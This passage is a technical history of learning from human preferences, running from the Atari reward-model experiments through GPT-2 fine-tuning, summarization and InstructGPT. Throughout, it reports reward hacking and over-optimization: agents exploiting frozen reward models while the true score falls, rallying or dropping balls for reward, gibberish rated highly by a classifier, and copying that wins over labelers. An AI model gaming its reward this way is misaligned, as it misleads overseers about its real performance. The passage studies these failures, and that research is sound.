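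The cause is a mismatch between the states the reward model learned from and the states in which the agent used it. Suppose $d_\pi(s)$ is how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$. If every labeled clip comes from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the reward model is accurate where $d_{\pi_0}$ is large. But the agent needs it to be accurate where $d_\pi$ is large for its current policy $\pi$, which training is meant to move away from $\pi_0$. A random Pong player misses most balls, so its clips presumably show many lost points and very few won points. The reward model can learn from these clips that losing a point is bad, but not that winning one is good.

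Christiano and colleagues described the problem as a reward model that captures only part of the true reward. Leike and colleagues emphasized a different error, in which the reward model sometimes predicts too high a reward for situations nobody has judged. Both may have contributed in Pong. Rahtz noticed that a Pong reward model trained on synthetic labels seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball. This is harmless as long as winning a point earns much more. But if a hit is worth 0.1, a lost point −1 and a won point nothing, the best strategy is to rally forever.

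The labels in this experiment were synthetic and correct for the clips they described, so human error can't explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback while the agent learns, not just beforehand.

### Starting from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues addressed the exploration problem by having a person show the agent where to go. They used six Atari games from the 2017 experiments and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these three are hard to explore. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game.

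Ibarz and colleagues trained their agent with a version of DQN from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Večerík and colleagues, 2017). DQN learns an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ and usually takes the action with the highest value. Their agent acted at random 10% of the time at first and soon only 1%. DQN learns repeatedly from a store of past steps, and rewards stored with those steps would go out of date as the reward model changed. They therefore stored no rewards and had the current reward model score each old step whenever the algorithm used it. The demonstrations stayed in the store permanently. An additional training term pushed the estimated value of the demonstrator's action above the values of all other actions by a fixed margin.

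Training went as follows:

1. The policy learned to imitate the demonstrations.
2. It played the game, and the annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from this play.
3. The reward model learned from these labels, and the policy then trained on the demonstrations again, now with rewards.
4. The policy played 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. New labels and an updated reward model followed each round.

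The schedules ranged from about 1,100 labels to 6,800. After the first 500 labels, about half of the rest came in the first 12 million of the 50 million steps. The feedback was not fully continuous, because the reward model stayed fixed within each round and human annotators, in experiments that had them, labelled clips only about every six hours, or every twelve rounds.

With preferences alone, the agent made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many labels it received, and more labels didn't help on Hero. Adding demonstrations improved the results, as the average scores show. The third column gives scores for the full label schedule with synthetic labels, some of which the system generated from the demonstrations.

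| Game | Preferences alone | Demonstrations and preferences | Demonstrations and true score | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Private Eye | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |

Salimans and Chen explain why a single demonstration can help so much. Suppose an agent has to choose correctly between two actions $N$ times in a row before it gets any reward. At random this takes about $2^N$ attempts, or a million for $N = 20$. They started their agent just before the end of a recorded game and moved the starting point back whenever it succeeded, so search time grew quadratically with $N$ instead of exponentially. Their agent scored 74,500 on Montezuma's Revenge, but it had access to the game score and could start from any point in the recording. The agent trained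 by Ibarz and colleagues could do neither. It reached rewarding places by imitating demonstrations, which gave annotators clips worth comparing.

A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, already helped a lot. Adding preferences beat pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games. The agents also did better than the demonstrator in Pong, where the demonstrator had lost by eight points on average. In Enduro, the demonstrator was much worse than the trained agents, and the demonstrations made the results worse.

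Private Eye was the exception in the other direction, because preference labels badly damaged a policy that had learned by imitation unless the system also created labels from the demonstrations. It did this by pairing each initial clip with a clip of the expert and recording the expert's as better. These labels, which required no extra human labeling, helped in all three hard games. They hurt in Breakout because the expert never used the trick of sending the ball through a tunnel behind the wall.

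### Reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels were better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, although the Enduro result had suggested that they would be most useful in games that are hard to explore. Annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, but this produced "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalized deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. Annotators gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of cases, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

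A simple example shows how well-meant encouragement can create a pit. Suppose annotators like to see the player walk towards a ladder and don't mind when it walks back. The reward model gives 1 for each step forwards and 0 for each step back. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that steps back and forth forever collects

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 50.$$

Walking 20 steps to the ladder and picking up a 10-point key is worth only about 26 points if no more reward follows. If the agent lost 1 point for each step back, moving back and forth would be worth about half a point, and the agent would go for the key.

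MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had already pointed to such cycles in earlier work on human rewards. They also ran an experiment that suggests why people's encouragement is hard to turn into a fixed reward. Online participants trained a virtual dog by rating each of its steps from −50 to 50. In the last episode, every dog took the same mediocre route. Participants gave the first step an average of about +10 if the dog had behaved badly before, but −18 if it had already been taking that route. They were rewarding improvement, which a reward model whose only input is the current moment can't represent. Such a model may keep rewarding a first step long after the agent has mastered it. Because the participants gave ratings rather than comparisons, this is only indirect evidence about the Atari annotators.

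### A better starting policy

The use of demonstrations anticipated how language models would be trained. A language model learns to imitate a great deal of human text before preference training, so its first answers are usually good enough to compare. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar difficulty at the start of training. A random agent explores little and does nothing coherent, so a teacher can't convey much by comparing its clips. *B-Pref* notes that demonstrations solve this but are often too expensive. PEBBLE instead starts with a practice period in which the agent gets rewards for reaching a wide variety of states. Curiosity can also replace demonstrations when the game score is available. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, a curiosity-driven agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without any demonstrations.

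Ibarz and colleagues normally kept the training term that favoured the demonstrator's actions active throughout training, but they also tried phasing it out. This improved the agent's performance in Enduro, because it no longer had to stay close to a weak player, but worsened it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A KL penalty involves the same trade-off, although it applies to whatever the policy produces and not only to situations from the demonstrations.

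### Training against a finished reward model

In the 2017 test without new labels, the reward model learned only from play at the start of training. Ibarz and colleagues tested a frozen reward model under more favorable conditions. For each game, they took the reward model from their most successful run, after it had learned from the full schedule of labels, and trained a new agent from scratch on its rewards.

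The new agent, trained with a finished reward model, did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had developed alongside them, even though getting good rewards from the first step should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. It found behaviours that earned high predicted rewards but not high game scores, and over time the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. Researchers later called the same pattern in language models over-optimization.

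The explanation for Pong does not fully explain this result, because the frozen model had seen good play. A reward model that learns alongside an agent gets corrected in the situations that agent reaches. A new agent makes different mistakes as it learns and can reach situations the old one never did. Ibarz and colleagues also found that their reward models matched the true score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, and an agent can exploit slightly mistimed rewards.

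Such exploits didn't last when the annotator kept labeling new clips. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score fall while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. But once the exploit made up a significant share of the agent's play, it also appeared in the clips, and the annotator marked it as bad. Only when the feedback was frozen did they find persistent reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is computed. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used this result in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to argue that people should give feedback throughout training. They still considered it an open question whether better reward models could prevent such exploits in practice, and thought this might be the greatest weakness of the approach.

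The evidence is suggestive but limited. Ibarz and colleagues ran each synthetic-label experiment three times and each human-label experiment once, and their plots of the collapse show one run per game. Most of the labels came from a program with access to the true score. Such a program detects every exploit that appears in a clip, while a person might miss some, as with the robot gripper that only appeared to be holding an object.

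Ibarz and colleagues also saw a case that is hard to classify in their own runs with human labels. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart. The researchers attributed this to a difference between what the annotators wanted and what the game rewards. It could equally count as reward hacking that survived continuing feedback, since the annotators presumably didn't want the agent to drop the ball.

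Ibarz and colleagues gave the test only half a page. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues repeated it more systematically in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), using the simulated Half-Cheetah robot, synthetic labels and 50 new agents for each setting. They kept the number of labels the same but varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labels. Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents perform worse. A strong agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model probably learned too little about the bad and middling behaviour that every new agent starts with. In a small grid world, averaging five reward models eliminated the failures, although Ibarz and colleagues had dropped their ensemble because it didn't seem to help.

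McKinney and colleagues argue that a reward model has not captured the task if it works only for the agent it was trained alongside. Other learned rewards have worked better for new agents. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function. New agents trained on the corrected versions came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, though, performance declined when the new agent trained for much longer than the agent used during the repair had.

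## The first transfer to language models, 2019

Less than a year after the Atari experiments with demonstrations, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried the method on text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They started from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next token of web pages, and used human comparisons to teach it four tasks. Two were to continue a book excerpt, one in a "positive and happy" way and the other in a "vividly descriptive" way. The other two were to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and to summarize Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read").

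The 2019 system kept the general design of the 2017 system, and three of its eight researchers had also worked on the earlier one. But nearly every component changed, and together the changes removed most of the features that had made Atari a control problem.

### From clips to whole responses

| | Atari and robots, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What people compared | two clips of 1 to 2 seconds, from different moments | four whole responses to the same prompt |
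| Reward | one per time step | one score per response |
| Starting policy | a random network | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters |
| Next state | output of a game emulator or physics simulator | the text so far plus one token |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | 0.99 or 0.995 | 1 |
| Episode | one endless game (Atari) | 24 tokens for style, up to 75 for summaries |
| Learning algorithm | A2C or TRPO | PPO |
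| Reward models | three, averaged | one |
| Choice of what to show people | pairs with the most disagreement | random samples |

In 2019, labelers saw the whole prompt $x$ and response $y$, whereas the 2017 raters had judged short clips. If the first sentence of a summary led to a bad second sentence, the labeler saw both. The reward model could therefore give the complete response a single score, $r(x, y)$. The learning algorithm no longer had to build a long-term plan from judgments of short clips, which had been its main task in 2017.

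The four responses also started from the same place, unlike the Atari clips. A language model can restart from the same prompt as often as needed, so any difference in quality comes from the responses themselves. Showing four at a time spread the cost of reading the prompt over more responses. The reward model's predicted probability that the labeler picks response $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}},$$

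which with two responses is the Bradley–Terry model. If one response scores 1 and the other three score 0, the prediction is that the labeler picks the first about 48% of the time.

Comparisons still couldn't determine the zero point of the scores, but this mattered much less. A response gets exactly one score whatever its length, so adding a constant to the scores can't change which response is best, though it could change which route was best in the corridor. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on GPT-2's original responses. They gave badly formatted responses, such as a continuation without a period between tokens 16 and 24, a fixed score of −1, which was therefore one standard deviation below the mean for the original responses.

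Training also no longer needed a simulator, because writing a token only adds it to the text. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) had already made this point about a network that composed melodies, where the usual term for random dynamics drops out of the equations.

Language tasks can be less predictable when the environment includes a person. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chat models on a fixed set of recorded conversations and treated the human partner as the environment. The person's reply to each of the model's turns became part of the next state, and the estimate of future reward took it into account. The rewards came from the person's reactions, such as the sentiment of the reply and the length of the conversation. Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty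 from this line of work but did not include a human partner who replies to the model.

The 2019 work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that, like TRPO, limits how far each update moves the policy. It still worked token by token. ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a close reading of the released code, shows that the reward model produced a number at every token, but the code kept only the last one. The code applied the KL penalty separately at each token.

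Suppose a three-token response scores 0.4 and the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.15. If the policy's log-probabilities for the three tokens exceed GPT-2's by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, the rewards are −0.03, 0.015 and $-0.075 + 0.4 = 0.325$. They add up to 0.31, the same as applying one penalty to the whole response, $0.4 - 0.15 \times 0.6$. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that this equivalence holds when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the score at the end of a 75-token summary would be discounted to less than half its value at the first token. According to Lambert, $\gamma$ is usually set to 1 because training is meant to improve the completion as a whole.

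Starting from a pretrained language model instead of a random network did the most to make exploration easier. A random network choosing among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would almost never write a sentence, and labelers could not judge which of four nonsense strings was happiest. GPT-2 already wrote passable prose, so the policy could explore by sampling from its own distribution. Ziegler and colleagues suggested choosing more informative samples for labeling, but left this to future work.

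Training runs were similar in size to those on Atari. A language model wrote two million continuations of 24 tokens each, or 48 million tokens, while an Atari agent took 50 million steps. But people saw a much larger share of what the language models produced. In the largest summarization runs, 60,000 labels covered up to 240,000 summaries, or 12% of those the policy wrote in training. On Atari, people had seen about half a percent of the agent's play.

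### What the KL penalty was for

PPO maximized a modified reward,

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\rho$ is the model before preference training. Averaged over the policy's responses, the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two.

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to do several jobs. It acts partly as an entropy bonus, which Jaques and colleagues had made explicit in their work on dialogue by splitting the divergence in two:

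$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \rho(y \mid x)\big] + H(\pi).$$

The entropy $H$ rewards variety, and the other term rewards text that was already probable under the original model.

An entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, was not an adequate substitute for the KL penalty in one test by Ziegler and colleagues. The reward came from a program they had trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Without a KL penalty, the policy answered three different book excerpts with the same text, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and the program rated its output 99.97% likely to be positive. With the entropy bonus instead, the policy reached the same rating with more varied gibberish.

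The penalty was also meant to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid, and so prevent the kind of failure seen in Pong when all the labels came from random play.

In the style tasks, the penalty for departing from GPT-2's probabilities was part of the task definition. Labelers judged only how happy or descriptive a continuation was, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

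A bug showed how well the penalty worked, whatever the reward. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text, but it also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a run.

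For the summarization tasks, $\beta$ stayed at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the style tasks, the system adjusted $\beta$ during training, by at most 2% per update, to hold the divergence near 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The penalty still allowed large changes, since at 10 nats a typical continuation is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times more probable under the trained policy than under the original model.

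### The best policy under the penalty

For a known reward, one can write down the policy that PPO is trying to reach. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\rho) + \beta \log Z$ into the objective for one prompt gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

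The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. (Ziegler and colleagues print the exponent as $\beta r$. With $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty, it has to be $r/\beta$.)

For example, a prompt might have two possible responses, with rewards of 0 and 1. The original model gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are $0.9 \times e^0 = 0.9$ and $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$, so the best policy gives the first response with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.45. Its expected reward is 0.45 and its penalty is about 0.20, for a total of 0.25. Leaving the model unchanged gives a total of 0.10. Always giving the better response has a reward of 1 but a penalty of $0.5 \times \log 10 \approx 1.15$, for a total of about −0.15, which is worse than leaving the model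 unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would give the better response more than 99.9% of the time, and with $\beta = 2$, only 15%.

Under this formula, a response that the original model gives once in a million tries needs a reward about $13\beta$ higher to become as probable as one it gives half the time. A response with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Training therefore penalizes the language model for moving away from the original model, whereas an Atari agent could end up playing nothing like its random starting policy without any penalty.

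Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They point out that without the penalty, the optimal model gives the single highest-scoring response every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for language models, partly because other methods of fitting a target distribution work well without it. The argument is stronger for continuing a story than for summarizing an article. They concede that for a summary one might care only about the single best output, but they see other benefits in keeping a full distribution, such as being able to measure the model's uncertainty.

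Their interpretation is still used. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to human preferences and to rewards from automatic correctness checks. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that the penalty preserves variety if the starting model is reasonably capable, though it reduces training accuracy somewhat, and that it can limit how much a weak model improves.

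The best policy at a given divergence from the original model has a known formula. Ziegler and colleagues estimated its reward for a 124-million-parameter model by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them, using the review classifier as the reward. After two million training episodes, PPO was still well short of the best possible reward for the same divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, reweighting would have needed too many samples, but PPO kept finding higher rewards. This is one practical reason to train a policy step by step even when the formula for the best one is known.

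### Labels during training

Ziegler and colleagues did not freeze the reward model at first. They expected a problem like the one in Pong if the policy moved far from GPT-2, so they built an online version in which people labeled the current policy's responses throughout training. The number of labels required before episode $n$ was

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\Big)^2\right),$$

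where $N_0$ is the size of the first batch and $N$ the total. Halfway through a run, three quarters of the labels after the first batch had to be in. If they were late, policy training paused.

The system trained the reward model once before the policy began to learn and retrained it 19 times during the run. Each time, the reward model started again from GPT-2 and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. On Atari, the reward model had learned continuously and only from recent labels. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to make the reward model and the policy share one network, hoping this would make the reward model harder to exploit. This didn't work because the reward model had at most 60,000 labels to learn from, while the policy had two million episodes.

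In the offline version, labelers compared only responses from the original model. For style, this worked as well as the online version. When each version was trained on 5,000 labels, labelers split 50–50 between offline and online for sentiment and 48–52 for descriptiveness. They preferred the offline versions to the original model 88% and 86% of the time, respectively, and using 20,000 labels brought almost no further gain. They also preferred the sentiment model trained on human labels to one trained on the review classifier 77% of the time.

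Fresh labels seemed to improve summaries. With 60,000 labels for each version, the online model beat the offline model on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, based on the majority vote of three labelers on 1,024 texts per dataset. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its table of results.) The researchers also found that the offline model often wrote inaccurate summaries.

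ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference, gave weaker support. The online model averaged 28.7 against 25.6 on news and 11.2 against 11.1 on Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues warned that the gap on news might be largely noise, because training runs varied considerably and repeating them with human labelers was expensive.

The human votes warrant some of the same caution. On Reddit posts, the model with 60,000 online labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, although doubling the labels is unlikely to make a model worse. If differences between runs can produce a 20-point gap in the wrong direction, a 28-point gap in favour of online labels is suggestive at best. The 28-point gap is more believable because it appeared on both datasets.

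### Smart copiers

The summarization models won their comparisons by copying. The online model trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers" because they skipped useless openings. The model's news summaries copied the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article began with a label such as "Winner:". The original GPT-2 also avoided such openings, so the reward model may have learned little more than to reward copying.

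Copying helped accuracy, since a sentence lifted from an article is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and found the copying model accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. A model trained to imitate reference summaries was accurate on 8 and 19, and the original GPT-2 on 6 and 6. The researchers told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying.

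Labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to summaries written by people 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. They also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained model's summary for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), however, describes the human summaries as accurate and better at capturing the overall message. Labelers wanted to work quickly, and "if the summary copies, then select it" was a quick rule to apply.

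Unlike the frozen reward models on Atari, this reward model had learned what the labelers chose, and new labels only confirmed it. The gripper that seemed to grasp an object was a similar case. New labels can correct a reward model's errors in predicting the labelers' choices, but not a difference between those choices and what the researchers wanted. That difference also limits what the 64% and 65% can show, because the votes came from the same pool of labelers, through the company Scale AI, as the training labels.

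The labels were noisy. When choosing the best of four responses, two of the researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time on sentiment and 61% on Reddit summaries. Two labelers agreed 38% and 46% of the time, and random choices would agree 25% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues thought it would help to ask easier questions, such as what was wrong with a summary. They had stopped using 1-to-10 ratings partly because the scores drifted as labelers got used to the changing policy. Knox and Stone had suspected something similar of their trainers ten years earlier.

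The problems went beyond the labels. A reproduction published in ICLR Blogposts matched the learning curves for the style tasks almost exactly but did not reproduce the copying behaviour on summaries. In the run it describes, one response that kept repeating "We're dating now" scored 2.09, about two standard deviations above GPT-2's average, and the KL penalty subtracted only about 0.6.

### From continuous labels to batches

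Ziegler and colleagues concluded that online labels were necessary for their best summaries, but they still decided to stop using them. One reason was that labeling, reward-model training and policy training ran as a single distributed system, so a bug in any part broke the whole run. Debugging was slow because they couldn't change one part at a time. They often had to switch to offline training to find a problem, then switch back.

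Quality control suffered most. According to OpenAI, labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model, and drops in quality often became apparent only after a run had ended. Scale checked workers by mixing in test questions on which trusted labelers had agreed. These used GPT-2's original responses, so they looked like the real questions at first but became easier to recognize as the policy changed. In a summarization run where the policy had learned to copy, for example, a worker could in principle have told the test questions from the real ones.

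The researchers also collected the offline labels under the fast schedule, because they initially believed that online labels would be crucial. The comparison between the two versions therefore measured the benefit of fresh labels but not the benefit of more careful labeling, which was the main reason to slow down.

They proposed working in batches. People label responses from the original model, the reward model learns from those labels, and the policy then trains with the reward model frozen. When training ends, people label responses from the new policy, and the cycle repeats. Each batch can take as long as quality control requires, and researchers can work on the reward model separately from the policy. Human labels are expensive and therefore few, so retraining the reward model from scratch on all of them takes little compute.

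Under this scheme, an exploit that appears early in a round persists until the round ends, whereas the Atari annotators could correct one during training. Until the next batch of labels, the KL penalty is the main protection, and researchers set its strength by guessing how far they can trust the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues did not test batched training, but cited a 2016 dialogue study by Jiwei Li and colleagues in which online and batched training performed similarly in simulation.

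## Fixed reward models in summarization and chat, 2020–2022

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), many of the same OpenAI researchers returned to the Reddit posts and alternated between collecting a large batch of labels and running PPO against a fixed reward model. OpenAI used the same approach for InstructGPT two years later, and it became standard for chat models.

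### One score at the end of a summary

The policy began as a model with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. Before preference training, it learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. PPO then trained it for a million episodes, each consisting of one summary. The reward model gave a score only at the end of an episode, when the policy wrote the end-of-text token. The discount factor was 1, as in 2019.

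The model therefore had to learn when to end a summary. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the system in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They suspect that the original code always sampled 48 tokens, cut the text at the first end-of-text token, and gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without one.

PPO still had to divide credit for the score among the tokens. A value network helped, as on Atari, but now it predicted a single final score from an unfinished summary. If adding a word raises the prediction from 1.0 to 1.6, the word gets credit for about 0.6, minus its share of the KL penalty. PPO also counted later changes in the prediction, with weights that shrank by 5% per token. In the 2019 system, the policy and the value function had shared one network. Stiennon and colleagues separated them because updates to the value function could damage the pretrained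 policy early in training. The value network started as a copy of the reward model, and this design reached a higher reward in a direct comparison.

### Better labels, bigger models and batches

Without a 30-minute deadline, the researchers could supervise the labelers much more closely. New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labelers. The researchers also answered labelers' questions in a chat room, held occasional video calls about disagreements, and fired the worst performers.

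Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Across all the labels used to train the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, when people chose the best of four responses and guessing gave 25%.

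The results were much better than in 2019. People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback over the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries over the Reddit users' about 65% of the time.

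Batching was one of several changes that could have contributed to this improvement. Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models, started from a supervised policy, trained their labelers, filtered the posts and separated the value network. They didn't run the new system with continuous labels, so nobody knows how it would have performed with them.

The evidence on the other changes is more direct. The larger policy clearly beat the smaller one. Doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8%, and doubling the number of labels raised it by about 1.1%.

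Better labels probably helped prevent the copying that had spoiled the 2019 summaries. Measured by pairs of neighbouring words, the larger feedback-trained model copied 46% of its summary from the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model of the same size. The choice of data may also have helped. Stiennon and colleagues did not train on news articles, partly because copying an article's opening sentences produces such a good summary. Their labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary. The researchers checked and mostly agreed, because many of the human summaries left out a key point or added facts that weren't in the article.

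Batching helped indirectly by giving the researchers time to improve the labels, but it also made the labels less current, which should have hurt quality if anything. The 2020 results are therefore compatible with Ziegler and colleagues' finding that fresh labels improved summaries, since the other changes may have more than made up for any quality lost to batching.

The labels did not all come from the starting policy either. The researchers trained four generations of reward models during the project, and we can work out what each one was trained on from the label counts they published.

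| Generation of reward model | Comparisons | Share that include a PPO policy's summary | Largest KL divergence of those PPO policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,800 | 0% | none |
| Second | 41,900 | 0% | none |
| Third | 47,100 | 6% | 1.8 nats |
| Fourth | 64,700 | 23% | 19 nats |

Each reward model stayed frozen while a policy trained against it. The final policies trained against the fourth and last generation of reward models, and ended up 14 and 18 nats from their supervised starting points. But that generation had already trained on summaries from policies about as far from their own starting points. The researchers chose which policies to sample from as they went along, without a systematic plan, and thought a simpler procedure could probably match their results.

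Training also took far more labor and computation than it had on Atari. Labeling the summaries took thousands of hours, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues lacked the resources to have labelers spend as much time writing good summaries for a supervised model to imitate. The 61% and 43% figures therefore compare training on feedback with imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, not summaries that took as much labor as the feedback.

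### InstructGPT and "a bandit environment"

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to almost anything a user might type. Most of their prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. About 40 contractors provided the demonstrations and the judgments, and training had three stages:

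1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons, which makes labeling faster. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these comparisons.
3. PPO trained the supervised model against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, with no new human labels.

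Ouyang and colleagues call the third stage "a bandit environment". It presents a random customer prompt, the model responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends.

PPO still updated the policy token by token, with a value function and a KL penalty at each token. Ouyang and colleagues gave one reason for the penalty, which was to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. For most of their models, they also mixed in updates that raised the probability of pretraining text, because PPO alone had worsened performance on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

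Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. Part of this gain came from the supervised stage, which had already produced a model that labelers liked better than GPT-3, and training on preferences with PPO improved it further.

The second and third stages can alternate indefinitely, with new comparisons of the current best policy's answers collected each time. In practice, most comparisons came from supervised policies and only some from PPO policies. The reward model was therefore trained mainly on answers written before PPO began, but it was used to score new answers as PPO changed the policy.

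### What "chat" meant

Only 8.4% of the customer prompts in the reward model's data were chat. Almost half were requests to generate text, such as a story. When a prompt contained a conversation, it included the earlier turns. The language model wrote the next reply and received a score for it, without any further response from the user.

For example, suppose a user asks why a program crashes. The model could guess the cause or ask for the error message. The guess is worth 3 to the user, while the question is worth 1 now but leads to an answer worth 5 in the next turn. The model faces the same choice as with the two doors in the corridor. If each reply gets a score for its immediate usefulness, training favours the guess, because the episode ends before the better answer can be scored.

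The labeler can correct for this by giving the question credit for what it is likely to lead to, as a trainer could in Knox and Stone's TAMER. The model can then learn to ask useful questions even though each episode has only one turn. But this depends on how well the labeler predicts the user's reaction. In InstructGPT, the labelers usually had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that labelers might misjudge even what the user wanted.

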